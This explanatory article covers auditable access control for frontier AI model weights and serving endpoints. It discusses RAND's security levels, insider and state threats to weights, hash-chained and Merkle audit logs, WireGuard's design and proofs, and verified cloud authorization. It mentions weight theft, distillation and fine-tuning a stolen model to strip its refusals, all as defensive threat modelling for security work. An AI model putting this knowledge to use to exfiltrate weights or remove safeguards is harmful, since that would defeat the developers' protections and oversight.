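# Auditable access control for frontier model endpoints and weight stores

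## Model endpoints, weight stores and what auditable access means

Access control for a frontier AI model is the set of measures a developer takes to limit who can use or copy the model. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable systems of its time. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

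Outsiders normally reach a model through a serving endpoint, a network address that accepts requests and returns outputs. The weights sit in a weight store, which consists of the storage systems that hold the finished model and the checkpoints (intermediate copies) left over from training. A developer has to restrict access to both. Access is auditable if someone other than the developer can check that only authorized parties got in and that the record of their access is complete. Companies have restricted access to computers for decades, but the methods for giving an outsider good grounds to believe that the restriction worked are newer and less settled.

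### The path of a request and the path of a weight file

When a law firm's software sends a question to a model, it attaches an API key, a long secret string that the developer issued to the firm. TLS, the encryption protocol behind secure websites, protects the request until it reaches the developer's gateway. The gateway decrypts the request, uses the key to find the firm's account, and checks that the account may use this model and has not exceeded its quota. A scheduler then picks a group of machines with spare capacity and usually batches the question with those of other customers. The inference engine, the program that runs the model, splits the text into tokens (fragments of words) and passes them through the weights, which are held in the memory of the GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. It produces the answer one token at a time. Filters may inspect the question and the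 answer, the system writes a record for billing and abuse detection, and the gateway returns the answer to the firm.

The serving stack is all the software between the request and its answer, and quite a few people can access what passes through it. The customer's programmers can read the API key, as can anyone who finds it in their code. At the developer, the engineers who run the gateway, the servers or the logs may be able to read the decrypted text. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud company's administrators may also have access. The customer sends and receives text but never handles the weights.

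A training cluster writes the model's weights to storage as a checkpoint, somebody selects that checkpoint for release, and a deployment system copies it to every data center that will serve the model. Each server fetches its share of the file, obtains a decryption key, decrypts the weights and moves them through main memory into GPU memory. The weights normally stay there unencrypted for as long as the model serves requests.

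*Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organization RAND (2024), lists five settings in which weights are held: training, research on the trained model, the developer's internal use, the public API, and installations that other organizations run on their own premises. Each has its own staff and software. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the study, said in an interview that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the laboratories that took security most seriously (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

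For deployed models, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, granting access according to a person's role, and keeping the weights on secure servers, never on local devices. This encryption does not protect the weights while the model is running, because a GPU ordinarily computes on decrypted numbers. An intruder who controls the server at that point can read them from memory. Some newer processors shield the memory that holds the decrypted weights and issue an attestation, a signed hardware report of which code is running inside the shielded area.

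### Misuse of the endpoint and theft of the weights

A thief with a stolen API key can use the model until the developer notices and cancels the key. The thief keeps any answers already delivered, but the requests have passed through the developer's filters and left entries in its logs.

A thief with the weights is under no such control. The developer cannot revoke a stolen copy, and monitoring the API cannot detect what the thief does with it, because the thief does not use the API. As Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris, a thief can also train the model a little further to remove the refusals the developer built in. Theft is financially attractive too, because a model costs far more to train than to run. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens. These are 2024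 figures for models now long superseded, but the gap between the two costs matters more than the exact amounts. RAND also knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

Nevo argued that how quickly a stolen model loses its value depends on what the thief wants it for. A country that wants to lead in AI gains a temporary advantage, perhaps of years. Someone who wants to do a particular terrible thing needs only a model that can do it, and the stolen model will still be able to do it after better models exist.

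The two losses overlap in distillation, the practice of training a second model to imitate the outputs of a first, which needs only ordinary access to the endpoint. Experts disagreed sharply about how closely an attacker could recover the original weights from outputs alone. Some thought it would be trivial, while others thought it mathematically impossible because nobody can infer 10 trillion bits from a billion. Nevo found the impossibility argument the strongest but declined to rely on it, because a usable copy may need far fewer bits than the full model and a popular service outputs a great many. Controlling the endpoint therefore helps protect the weights.

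### Authentication, authorization and audit

Authentication establishes which person or machine is making a request. Authorization decides whether to allow the request. An audit examines the records afterwards to find out what happened. A system can do any one of these well and fail at the others. For example, it might identify an employee correctly but let them copy a file they don't need for their job.

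The most common way to authenticate is with a password. The user has to send it to log in, so a fake login page can capture it, and a thief can then use it from anywhere. Much traffic between programs relies instead on bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who holds it can use, without further proof. Ordinary API keys work the same way, and they are often leaked. In a 2023 scan of PyPI, a public library of Python code, Tom Forbes found 57 working keys to Amazon's cloud service that programmers had published by mistake, a result RAND cites.

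Key-based authentication lets a user log in without sending the secret. The user's device holds a private key, and the server holds the matching public key. Typically, the server sends a fresh random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the server checks the signature against the public key. An eavesdropper learns only a signature on that number, which will not work a second time. An attacker who copies the server's user database gets only public keys, which can't be used to log in. For staff who work with weights or with code that can reach them, RAND recommends hardware security keys from its second level of protection upward, with a new check after a short interval such as 60 seconds. Malicious software on an unlocked laptop may still be able to make the key sign requests the user did not intend, and a valid signature does not show whether the key's owner has good motives.

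Authorization has to account for the motives of the people given access, and the risk grows with their number. Nevo gives the example of a chief executive who has 50 employees with full read access to the weights and is 98 percent sure that each is honest. The chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent, which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak. The 98 percent is illustrative and the calculation treats the employees as independent of one another, but the conclusion holds under many other assumptions. At its third security level, RAND would let at most 100 people run arbitrary code on the weights with limited output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 copy them. Under Nevo's assumption, even 20 people create about a one-in-three risk of a leak. Experts RAND consulted disagreed about such caps. Some held that weights cannot be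 secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

Nevo proposes avoiding the dispute by changing what access consists of. Every customer of a public model already has access to its weights, in a sense, through an interface that returns only the model's answers. Researchers inside the company could have a wider choice of such interfaces, each letting them do their work without being able to read the weight file.

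### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base of a security claim is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold. For example, the claim that only paying accounts get answers depends on the gateway, the account database, the encryption library and the operating system beneath them. A bug in the invoicing page doesn't let anyone in, as long as the page runs apart from these components. The claim that nobody can copy the weights has a much larger base, which also includes the storage system, the key management, the inference engine, the GPU drivers and the firmware.

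Size matters because programmers make mistakes at some rate per line. As a hypothetical, suppose that they leave 0.5 security flaws in every 1,000 lines:

- 4,000 lines hold 2 flaws on average;
- 400,000 lines hold 200.

If the flaws fall at random, the smaller program has roughly a 14 percent chance of containing none, and the larger program's chance is effectively zero. Real flaw rates vary widely and many flaws are useless to an attacker, so only the proportions are meaningful. They suggest that a program cut to a hundredth of its size, with no other improvement, would probably still contain a flaw. The greater benefit is that a few people can read 4,000 lines closely, and may be able to write a formal specification (a mathematical statement of what the program must do) and prove that the code meets it.

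Even mature, heavily scrutinized software has serious flaws. RAND counted 21 high-severity vulnerabilities over nine years in OpenSSL, a leading implementation of TLS. Machine-learning software is worse. Nevo described sprawling dependencies, GPU firmware that usually goes unaudited, and widely used tools whose documentation warns against running them in a secure environment. RAND judged that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review. For its third security level, RAND therefore recommends that any code with access to the weights offer only simple operations and use as little outside code as possible.

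Even a simple access rule can be badly chosen, however. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight when given its position in the file. The function might be a few lines long and free of bugs, but an employee could copy the whole model by calling it once for every position. A proof that the function meets its specification would be valid but useless against this theft, because the specification permits it.

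### Records that resist rewriting

An auditor investigating a theft depends on records that the thief, or a company embarrassed by the theft, may have been able to edit. The usual defence relies on a hash function, which turns any input into a short, fixed-length value. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same value.

In a hash chain, each new hash covers the latest record together with the previous hash. With *r* for a record, *h* for a hash and ‖ for joining two strings:

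h(i) = HASH( h(i−1) ‖ r(i) )

If somebody alters record 500, hash 500 and every hash after it change. An outsider who kept a copy of the newest hash will see that the altered log no longer produces it. But checking is laborious, because confirming that an early record belongs to a chain of a million records requires the outsider to recompute nearly the whole chain.

A Merkle tree reduces that work. The log hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single value, the root, covers every record. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies such a log for the certificates that identify websites. The log puts one prefix before each record and a different one before each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off an interior node of the tree as a record.

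In a log of eight records, numbered 0 to 7, an auditor who holds record 3 and the published root can check that record 3 is in the log using three hashes from the log's operator: the hash of record 2, the joint hash of records 0 and 1, and the joint hash of records 4 to 7. The auditor hashes record 3, then combines the result with each of these hashes in order, covering records 2 and 3, then 0 to 3, then 0 to 7. If the final hash equals the root, record 3 is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the common size of 32 bytes per hash.

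A similar proof shows that the log has only grown, with the old records still present, unchanged and in order. Given an old root and a new one, the operator supplies enough hashes to rebuild both. For a log that grew from three records to seven, Laurie and colleagues work out a proof of four hashes. For about a million records, the maximum is 21.

These proofs cover only what is in the log. Suppose a developer logs every decryption of its weights, but an engineer copies them from a backup server not connected to the logging system. Every proof will still be valid, and the log will contain no trace of the theft. A Merkle tree also does not guarantee that a record was true when the system wrote it.

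Laurie and colleagues state that their logs detect bad certificates but do not prevent them. To address missing entries, they propose that browsers eventually refuse any certificate without evidence of logging, which would make unlogged certificates useless. A weight store could apply the same principle by releasing a decryption key only to a requester who presents a receipt from the log. The software that releases the key would then become part of the trusted computing base, and the guarantee would cover only copies of the weights that need that key.

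A dishonest operator could also keep two logs, each of which passes every test, and show each auditor a different one. Laurie and colleagues treat this as an unsolved weakness of their design. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, has outside parties check each log, sign its published state and, if they wish, keep a full copy. The operator would then need accomplices to show auditors different logs.

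### RAND's five levels and the field's priorities in 2026

Much of the vocabulary for attacks on weights comes from RAND's 2024 study. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. Some exploit faulty authentication or stolen credentials. Others bypass access controls altogether, through a forgotten copy, a bribed employee, a compromised supplier or an armed break-in. Strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another.

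The RAND study sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level for each. A system at one of the first four levels should probably stop attackers in the corresponding class. RAND makes a weaker claim for the top level, that a system could plausibly be said to stop most operations by OC5 attackers.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of what RAND asks for |
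|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | A log of which account opened the weights, and when |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts | A record of every sensitive interaction, open to new entries but closed to edits |
| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, and caps on the number of people with access |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-level organizations | Hardware protection for the logs, and four independent layers of security |
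| SL5 | OC5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states | Complete network isolation except for production use, and formal verification of key hardware |

The levels are expert estimates that RAND offers as a way to calibrate effort, and it says expressly that they are not a compliance standard. The experts agreed closely on the lower two levels but disagreed at the top. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The logging requirements serve the company's own security team, so a developer could meet all of them and still have no evidence to show an outsider beyond its own word.

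Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a field-wide agenda published in July, reported that organizations and regulators still lacked practical ways to verify whether a company complies with the security standards it cites. Fourteen workshop participants scored possible priorities by importance, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be. A national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI came first, ahead of better incident information sharing and permission systems for AI agents. Four of the ten most important items bear directly on auditable access: confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it (fourth), protocols for auditing AI companies (seventh), a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights (eighth) and formal verification of security properties (ninth).

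None of the four is among the ten most cost-effective priorities, the first of which is a shared library of guidance and specifications for red-teaming, in which hired experts try to break in. The ranking weighs importance against effort and the work already under way, so the experts who did the scoring apparently consider the technical items valuable but either hard to do or already being done. So few people scored the items that a difference of a place or two means little. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells audits and red-teaming to AI laboratories, and another co-founded a firm whose products monitor AI agents. The authors disclose these commercial interests, and RAND had independent reviewers look for their influence.

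The proposed weight module takes the argument for a small trusted base close to its limit. It would store the weights and do all the computing inside one sealed device, with no operating system or general-purpose instructions, only a fixed interface for querying the model. It would not prevent distillation. Gekker and colleagues expect such a device to be easier to verify formally than an ordinary GPU, and estimate that it is several years from production. They note that formal verification has historically taken extreme amounts of labour and that few engineers could do it, but they think AI coding agents may reduce the effort required. Among other projects, they suggest building logging software with a mathematical guarantee that its audit trail is complete.

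## WireGuard: a small tunnel with fixed cryptography and a key for each machine

WireGuard is virtual private network (VPN) software, which joins computers into a private network over the public internet. It encrypts every packet (a unit of network data) sent between two machines, over a connection called a tunnel, and accepts packets only from machines whose public keys an administrator has listed. Companies use VPNs to give staff and remote servers access to internal systems, so a VPN can serve as the first access check for a weight store or a private serving endpoint.

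*WireGuard* (Donenfeld, 2017) presents the program as a replacement for IPsec, the standard way to build tunnels in Linux, and OpenVPN, which relies on TLS. Both are much larger than WireGuard, which takes fewer than 4,000 lines of code on Linux. According to the project's website, WireGuard is kept small so that one person can review it, whereas auditing the older systems is overwhelming even for large teams of experts. But WireGuard runs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw elsewhere in the kernel could expose its keys. The tunnel's trusted computing base therefore includes the rest of the kernel and is far larger than WireGuard itself.

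### A weight store that only listed keys can reach

Each machine has a private key and a matching public key of 32 bytes. The administrator of a machine gives WireGuard a table of the other machines it may talk to, with the addresses that each may use inside the tunnel. As an invented example, suppose a developer keeps a model's weights on one storage server and wants three machines to reach it. The table on the storage server might look like this:

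| Machine | Public key (shortened) | Allowed address |
|---|---|---|
| Serving machine A | pX4f... | 10.20.0.11 |
| Serving machine B | Lm9c... | 10.20.0.12 |
| Release workstation | v7Qd... | 10.20.0.50 |

The storage software accepts connections only through the tunnel. A firewall lets all three addresses download the model, but only 10.20.0.50 may upload a new version.

WireGuard uses the table for both outgoing and incoming packets. When the store sends a packet to 10.20.0.11, WireGuard looks up A's public key under that address and encrypts the packet with the temporary key it has agreed on with A. When a packet arrives, WireGuard decrypts it, reads the source address inside, and checks that the table assigns this address to the machine whose temporary key decrypted the packet.

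Suppose an intruder controls serving machine A and wants to replace the model with a tampered copy. The intruder sends a packet with the workstation's address, 10.20.0.50, as its source. The packet decrypts correctly because it came through A's session, but WireGuard drops it because the table assigns that address to a different key. A source address is weak evidence of who sent a packet on the ordinary internet, but inside the tunnel it identifies one private key, so a simple firewall rule is enough to separate downloads from uploads.

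### The handshake

Two machines need temporary keys before they can exchange data. WireGuard always uses the same algorithms to create and use them:

| Algorithm | What it does |
|---|---|
| Curve25519 | Derives a secret that two machines share, from the private key of one and the public key of the other |
| HKDF | Turns shared secrets into encryption keys |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | Encrypts data and adds a tag that reveals tampering |
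| BLAKE2s | Computes hashes and short authentication codes |

Curve25519 performs a Diffie-Hellman exchange. If one machine has the private number *a* and publishes g^a, and another has *b* and publishes g^b, both can compute g^(ab). An eavesdropper who sees only the two public values cannot feasibly compute it.

Each machine has a static key pair, which stays the same, and creates a fresh ephemeral pair for every handshake. Two static and two ephemeral pairs allow four Diffie-Hellman combinations between the machines, and WireGuard uses all of them, so that an attacker who steals some of the keys still lacks part of the input. Lipp, Blanchet and Bhargavan (2019), in *A Mechanised Cryptographic Proof of the WireGuard Virtual Private Network Protocol*, set out the calculation in full. In the simplified version below, *s* and *e* are A's static and ephemeral private keys, *S* and *E* are the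 store's public ones, and *C* is a running secret that absorbs each new ingredient:

- C, k1 = HKDF(C, DH(e, S))
- C, k2 = HKDF(C, DH(s, S))
- C = HKDF(C, DH(e, E))
- C = HKDF(C, DH(s, E))
- C, k3 = HKDF(C, optional pre-shared key)
- two traffic keys = HKDF(C)

The store reaches the same values from its own private keys and A's public ones. Suppose serving machine A opens the connection:

1. **A sends an initiation of 148 bytes.** It contains a random session number, A's ephemeral public key, A's static public key encrypted with k1, and the current time encrypted with k2. The store decrypts A's static key, finds it in the table, and checks the time. Computing k2 takes either A's private key or the store's own, so the store has good evidence of who is calling from a single message.
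2. **The store sends a response of 92 bytes.** It contains a second session number, the store's ephemeral public key, and an empty message encrypted with k3. If the tag on the empty message is valid, A knows that it has reached the real store.
3. **A sends the first data packet.** The store sends no data until this packet arrives. Someone who had stolen the store's private key could forge an initiation in A's name, but could not derive the traffic keys needed for this step.

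The machines repeat the handshake about every two minutes, refuse to use traffic keys older than three minutes, and erase old keys from memory. A thief who records the encrypted traffic and steals the static keys a month later therefore cannot decrypt the recording.

### No reply to strangers

Both handshake messages include a short authentication code, mac1, whose key comes from the recipient's public key. The store checks this code before doing any heavy computation. If the code is wrong, the store drops the message without replying, so someone scanning the internet cannot tell that WireGuard is running there. A sender who knows the store's public key but is not in the table passes the mac1 check, fails the next one, and normally receives no reply either. By contrast, a public API must complete a TLS connection with anyone who asks before it can read their API key.

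The store also keeps the latest timestamp from each listed machine and discards any initiation that isn't newer, which stops an attacker from replaying an old one. When the store is overloaded, it may answer an initiation that has a valid mac1 with an encrypted cookie, computed from the sender's network address and a secret that changes every two minutes. The sender then has to repeat its message with a second code based on the cookie. This confirms that the sender can receive messages at the address it claims, so the store can limit attempts from each address.

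### What the proofs cover

Researchers have analysed WireGuard in two kinds of mathematical model. A symbolic model assumes the cryptographic algorithms are perfect, so nobody can decrypt a message without its key, and a computer can then work through what an attacker could do with the messages. A computational model treats messages as strings of bits, and a proof in it puts an upper limit on the probability that an attacker succeeds, given stated assumptions about the algorithms.

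*Formal Verification of the WireGuard Protocol* (Donenfeld and Milner, 2017, revised June 2018) presents a symbolic model of the protocol for the Tamarin prover. The model omits the cookies and assumes an attacker who controls the network and can steal keys at any time. The paper proves that once two machines agree on a session key, it stays secret unless the attacker obtains both the static and the ephemeral private key of one machine, along with the pre-shared key if there is one. It also proves that two machines with the same session key always agree on each other's identity, even if the attacker has every key.

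In *A Cryptographic Analysis of the WireGuard Protocol*, Dowling and Paterson wrote a computational proof by hand. They had to alter the protocol slightly because the packet that completes the handshake already uses the session key they wanted to prove secret.

Lipp and colleagues used a tool called CryptoVerif to prove the unaltered protocol, including its data packets, secure in a computational model. The tool rewrites the protocol in small steps, each almost impossible for an attacker to notice, until the security property is obvious. The proof of authentication and message secrecy needed 36 instructions from the researchers, went through 168 versions of the protocol, and took 14 minutes on one processor core. It assumes that BLAKE2s behaves like a random function, that ChaCha20-Poly1305 is secure, and that a version of the Diffie-Hellman problem is hard.

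Their model also described Curve25519 more exactly than earlier ones. Most proofs about Diffie-Hellman assume that different public keys produce different secrets, but on Curve25519, public keys come in groups of eight that all produce the same secrets. Lipp and colleagues found that an attacker who had stolen all the static and ephemeral keys could use this to give two machines the same session keys while each was mistaken about the other's identity. Donenfeld and Milner had correctly proved this impossible in their model, which had no equivalent keys. The attack is hardly realistic, since it requires stealing all those keys first, and mixing the static public keys into the calculation would prevent it. But it shows auditors that a correct proof can miss an attack because its model simplifies the arithmetic.

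A more practical weakness is that WireGuard does not guarantee anonymity. An observer with a list of candidate public keys can compute mac1 for each and see which one matches a message. The initiation reveals the store's key this way, and the response reveals A's. Donenfeld accepted this so that machines would not reply to strangers. *A Unified Symbolic Analysis of WireGuard* (Lafourcade, Mahmoud and Ruhault, 2024) combined and extended the earlier models, added the cookies, and confirmed the flaw. An observer can identify a user even behind a shared access point. Someone with the public keys could therefore see which machines fetch weights from the store and when, but could not read the weights.

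The same study found a problem in how WireGuard handles keys in memory. To save time, implementations compute the static-static secret, DH(s, S), when the administrator sets up the tunnel, and keep it in memory. Lafourcade and colleagues consider a user whose private key never leaves a smart card, so malicious software cannot copy it. The software can still read the precomputed secret from the WireGuard process's memory, and in their model this makes the attacker as powerful as one who has the private key. A developer that bought hardware keys for the machines around its weight store might therefore get less protection than it expected. The researchers proposed changes for both problems and proved them secure.

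### Errors in running code

These proofs cover the protocol, but its implementation can still contain errors. WireGuard's Curve25519 code has its own proofs. The project's *Formal Verification* page lists HACL* and Fiat-Crypto as the sources of this C code, which is generated from machine-checked specifications. Assurance for the rest of the code comes from reading and testing.

In 2026 Robben and Vanhoef, in *Security Testing of WireGuard Implementations*, tested eight versions of the program, five official and three from other developers. Because the original design paper leaves much of the behavior implicit, they first wrote out every state, timer and packet-handling rule, then derived about 30 checks from them. Their software, blacknoise, joins the tunnel as a listed machine, sends malformed or unexpected messages, and monitors the responses. They did five checks by reading the source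 code.

| Implementation | Mistake | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| wireguard-lwip, for small devices | Compared the table with a packet's destination instead of its source | A listed machine could pose as any other |
| NetBSD | Accepted certain invalid ephemeral keys | A predictable shared secret, or a crash in diagnostic builds |
| BoringTun, from Cloudflare | Used a 32-bit packet counter on 32-bit processors | Two packets encrypted with the same key and counter |
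| BoringTun | Did not pad packets | An observer could read their exact length |
| BoringTun | Tied cookies to an address without its port | Clients behind one router could use each other's cookies |
| Official Linux version | Erased some keys with a command that a compiler may remove | Keys left in memory |

Most of these matter little in practice. To overflow BoringTun's counter, for example, a machine would have to send about 24 million packets a second for the full three minutes a session key can last. Robben and Vanhoef found a clear security impact only in the wireguard-lwip mistake, which its developers have since fixed. That mistake would have let the intruder on serving machine A send packets from the workstation's address and upload a tampered model to the weight store, even though the handshake worked as the proofs describe.

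Robben and Vanhoef think WireGuard's design partly explains why they found so few serious errors. An implementation that mishandles the other machine's public key derives the wrong traffic keys, so the tunnel fails at once. In TLS 1.3, a faulty program can skip the separate step of checking the other side's certificate and still connect. WireGuard's address check is also a separate step. No encryption key depends on it, so wireguard-lwip could carry ordinary traffic with no sign that the check was wrong. An audit should probably concentrate on checks that no encryption key depends on.

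All eight versions share one weakness. WireGuard lets a machine change networks by sending replies to the address the latest valid packet came from. An attacker who can watch the traffic can copy a packet, change its outer source address, and try to deliver the copy before the original. If the copy arrives first, replies go to the wrong address. Robben and Vanhoef confirmed on Linux that doing this to both machines cuts them off from each other until somebody reloads an address from the configuration. The attacker can't read anything, but could interrupt the loading of a model. Entering the address by hand doesn't prevent the attack, because the programs overwrite it, so the researchers want an option to switch roaming off for machines that never move.

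### Fixed suites and cryptographic agility

IPsec and TLS let the two ends choose among several algorithms when they connect, a property called cryptographic agility. If researchers break one algorithm, administrators can disable it and keep using the others. The two ends can also run different versions of the software, so administrators can upgrade them gradually.

When two machines negotiate which algorithms to use, an attacker can interfere so that they settle on a weak one that neither would have preferred. This is called a downgrade attack. Old algorithms also tend to stay available long after experts advise against them, because some customer still needs them. Lipp and colleagues describe how standards and their implementations can grow until nobody can study them as a whole. WireGuard prevents downgrade attacks by using a fixed cryptographic suite with no negotiation, which also leaves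 much less code to read.

Donenfeld acknowledges that if someone finds a hole in one of WireGuard's algorithms, every machine has to update. Updating them gradually would be hard because WireGuard mixes the names of its algorithms and its protocol version into the first hash. Machines that differ on either cannot derive matching keys. An operator could run an old tunnel and a new one side by side, but attackers could keep using the old one until the operator closed it.

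How much this matters depends on who controls the machines. A developer that owns every machine in its weight store's table can schedule one upgrade for all of them. Customers of a public API run their own software and update it when they like, so the case for agility is much stronger there.

### Post-quantum versions

A large enough quantum computer could break Curve25519, and with it every WireGuard handshake. An attacker can record an encrypted transfer of weights now and decrypt it once such a computer exists.

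Donenfeld judged in 2017 that post-quantum algorithms, which should resist quantum computers, were not yet practical for WireGuard, so he offered an optional pre-shared key as a substitute. An attacker who breaks Curve25519 but lacks this key still cannot compute the traffic keys. However, the administrator has to deliver the pre-shared key to both machines secretly, which a public key doesn't require.

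In 2021 other researchers published PQ-WireGuard, which replaces Diffie-Hellman with key encapsulation. In key encapsulation, one machine uses the other's public key to create a random secret and a ciphertext, and only the holder of the private key can recover the secret from the ciphertext. Two machines that know each other's static Diffie-Hellman public keys can compute a shared secret before either sends anything, but encapsulation needs at least one message. PQ-WireGuard therefore uses a pre-shared key in place of that initial secret. The paper suggests deriving it from the two machines' public keys, assuming attackers don't know those public keys.

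PQ-WireGuard's designers supplied both a computational and a symbolic proof. In *A Tale of Two Worlds, a Formal Story of WireGuard Hybridization*, Lafourcade, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) found a mistake in the symbolic proof, which had missed some attacks in which two machines share a key but disagree about who is at the other end. PQ-WireGuard had also inherited WireGuard's anonymity flaw. The team repaired the design and combined it with the original WireGuard to make Hybrid-WireGuard, which remains secure as long as either the classical or the post-quantum half does. It still needs only two handshake messages, and the team implemented it in Rust.

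Two existing systems add post-quantum protection to WireGuard with less disruption. NordLynx, a WireGuard variant, completes the ordinary handshake and then runs a post-quantum exchange inside the tunnel. This protects recorded traffic, but an attacker who could already break Curve25519 and alter messages could still defeat the handshake. Rosenpass, an implementation of PQ-WireGuard, runs next to an unmodified WireGuard and gives it a new pre-shared key every two minutes. It adds a second program to the trusted computing base, and the two handshakes together take four messages.

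On this evidence, a fixed suite can survive a new threat, partly because Donenfeld left room for one additional key. Anyone who wants Hybrid-WireGuard still faces the upgrade problem, because every machine would have to install it. The error in the earlier proof is also a reason not to rush, since a replacement suite needs new proofs that must themselves be checked. Because cryptographers have had less time to attack post-quantum algorithms, Lafourcade and colleagues recommend making them easy to swap, and their software allows this. A developer could choose the algorithms when building the program, which would still leave the two ends nothing to negotiate.

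### Who controls the list

Anyone who can edit the store's table can let in a new machine, and no proof about the handshake would reveal it. WireGuard deliberately leaves distributing public keys to other tools. Tailscale, a company that sells private networks built on WireGuard, uses a central server to tell each machine which keys to accept. Tailscale's *Tailnet Lock white paper* acknowledges that an attacker who took over this server could distribute their own keys and read or alter the traffic.

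When a customer turns on Tailscale's Tailnet Lock, each machine rejects any new key that lacks a signature from a signing key the customer has chosen to trust. The private signing keys never leave the customer's machines. A hash chain records changes to the set of trusted signers but not the signatures that admit individual machines, so an auditor who wanted a full history of admissions to a weight store would need to keep those signatures as well. Tailscale's server still supplies access policies and packet filters, which the signatures on machine keys do not cover.

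Even a correct list identifies only machines. If an intruder takes control of serving machine A, or an employee misuses it, the request still carries a valid key, comes from a permitted address, and is for a download that A is entitled to make. An administrator can remove A's key afterwards but cannot recover the weights. WireGuard handles packets and doesn't identify which file a packet belongs to, who asked for it, or why. The storage software therefore has to record the file and the person, and an approval process has to record the reason.

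### Tunnel identity in front of model endpoints

Tailscale has applied the same idea to model requests. In January 2026 it announced an early version of Aperture, a gateway between an organization's staff and the models they use (Tailscale, 2026). Aperture is meant to stop organizations from distributing API keys to laptops, servers and automated agents.

A program on an employee's laptop sends its request to Aperture through the tunnel, with a placeholder instead of an API key. According to Tailscale's *How Aperture works*, Aperture then looks up the request's source address with Tailscale and receives the user's login name, an identifier for the device, and any tags that describe the device's role. Aperture checks that the user may use the requested model, adds the organization's real API key, and forwards the request to the provider over TLS.

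No one can use a model until an administrator writes a rule, called a grant. Tailscale's *Centralize LLM access and spending* gives an example grant that lets a machine-learning team use every model, and explains how to limit it to one provider's models. Programmers never have a working API key, so they can't publish one by accident. To gain access, an outsider would need control of an enrolled machine or its private key.

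The organization's API key is now kept in one place, and the outside provider still sees only that key. For a model the organization runs itself, Tailscale's *What is Aperture?* describes putting the gateway in front of the model without opening its endpoint to the public internet. Every request can then depend on a machine's tunnel identity from beginning to end.

Aperture also records the user, the model, the number of tokens and, unless an administrator turns this off, the full request and response, none of which the tunnel can record. An investigator could read what somebody asked the model and perhaps infer the purpose. But the records don't always identify one person. If several people share one of the connectors that bring in machines from outside the network, all their requests appear under one name. A server with tags and no user appears under a name made from the tags, such as "tag:api,tag:prod".

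Aperture processes the record of each request after the response has finished, so a user can receive an answer before the record exists. Administrators can also set the retention period for request contents to zero, which leaves only the usage figures. These choices are reasonable for a company that wants to manage its costs and protect its employees' privacy, but they mean an outside auditor has to rely on the organization under audit to keep the evidence complete.

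## Amazon's verified authorization engine and hypervisor component

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has applied machine-checked proof to production code that its engineers have to keep changing, whereas the WireGuard proofs concern a small protocol with a fixed design. AWS has done this for the engine that authorizes requests to its services and for part of a hypervisor, the software that lets several customers' virtual machines share one physical computer. A developer that keeps weights in a rented cloud relies on the authorization engine to enforce its access rules and on the hypervisor to stop other customers from reading its memory.

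### How the engine decides

AWS customers write policies that set out who may do what with their files, databases and other resources. More than 200 AWS services call the authorization engine before they act on a request, for a total of over a billion calls a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, presented in May 2025, describes how Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues spent four years replacing the old engine with a verified one.

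A policy is a list of statements. Each has an effect (Allow or Deny), a principal (the person or program making the request), an action, a resource and sometimes a condition. The engine finds the statements that match a request and returns one of three answers:

- explicit deny, if any matching statement denies the request;
- allow, if at least one matching statement allows it and none denies it;
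- implicit deny, if no statement matches.

As an invented example, suppose a developer writes this policy for its weight store:

| Statement | Effect | Principal | Action | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow | Ana, a researcher | Read | weights/* |
| 2 | Deny | Everyone | Read | weights/unreleased/* |

The star matches any string of characters. If Ana asks to read weights/released/model-7, only statement 1 matches, and the answer is allow. If she asks to read weights/unreleased/model-8, both statements match, and the answer is explicit deny. If she asks to delete weights/released/model-7, neither statement matches, because both apply only to reading, and the answer is implicit deny. The order of the statements does not affect the answer.

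### The specification and the proof

The team wrote its specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The central rule takes only a few lines, much like the list above. To check that the specification meant what they intended, the engineers proved 52 lemmas (small theorems) about it. One, Deny Trumps Allow, comes from AWS's public documentation. Under this lemma, a single matching Deny statement makes the answer an explicit deny for any set of policies and any request.

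Testing could confirm this only for particular policies. Because of the lemma, an auditor who finds statement 2 in force knows that the engine will refuse every request to read the unreleased folder, without looking through thousands of other statements for an exception.

A specification can be simple because it doesn't have to be fast. The one for matching text against `*` wildcards is a short function whose running time can grow exponentially with the length of the text. The production version's running time grows at most with the square of the length, but its code takes 220 lines, 111 of which only help the verifier and disappear when the program is compiled. The engineers proved that the two versions return the same answer on every input. They also wrote faster versions of essentially every other function in the specification and proved them equivalent.

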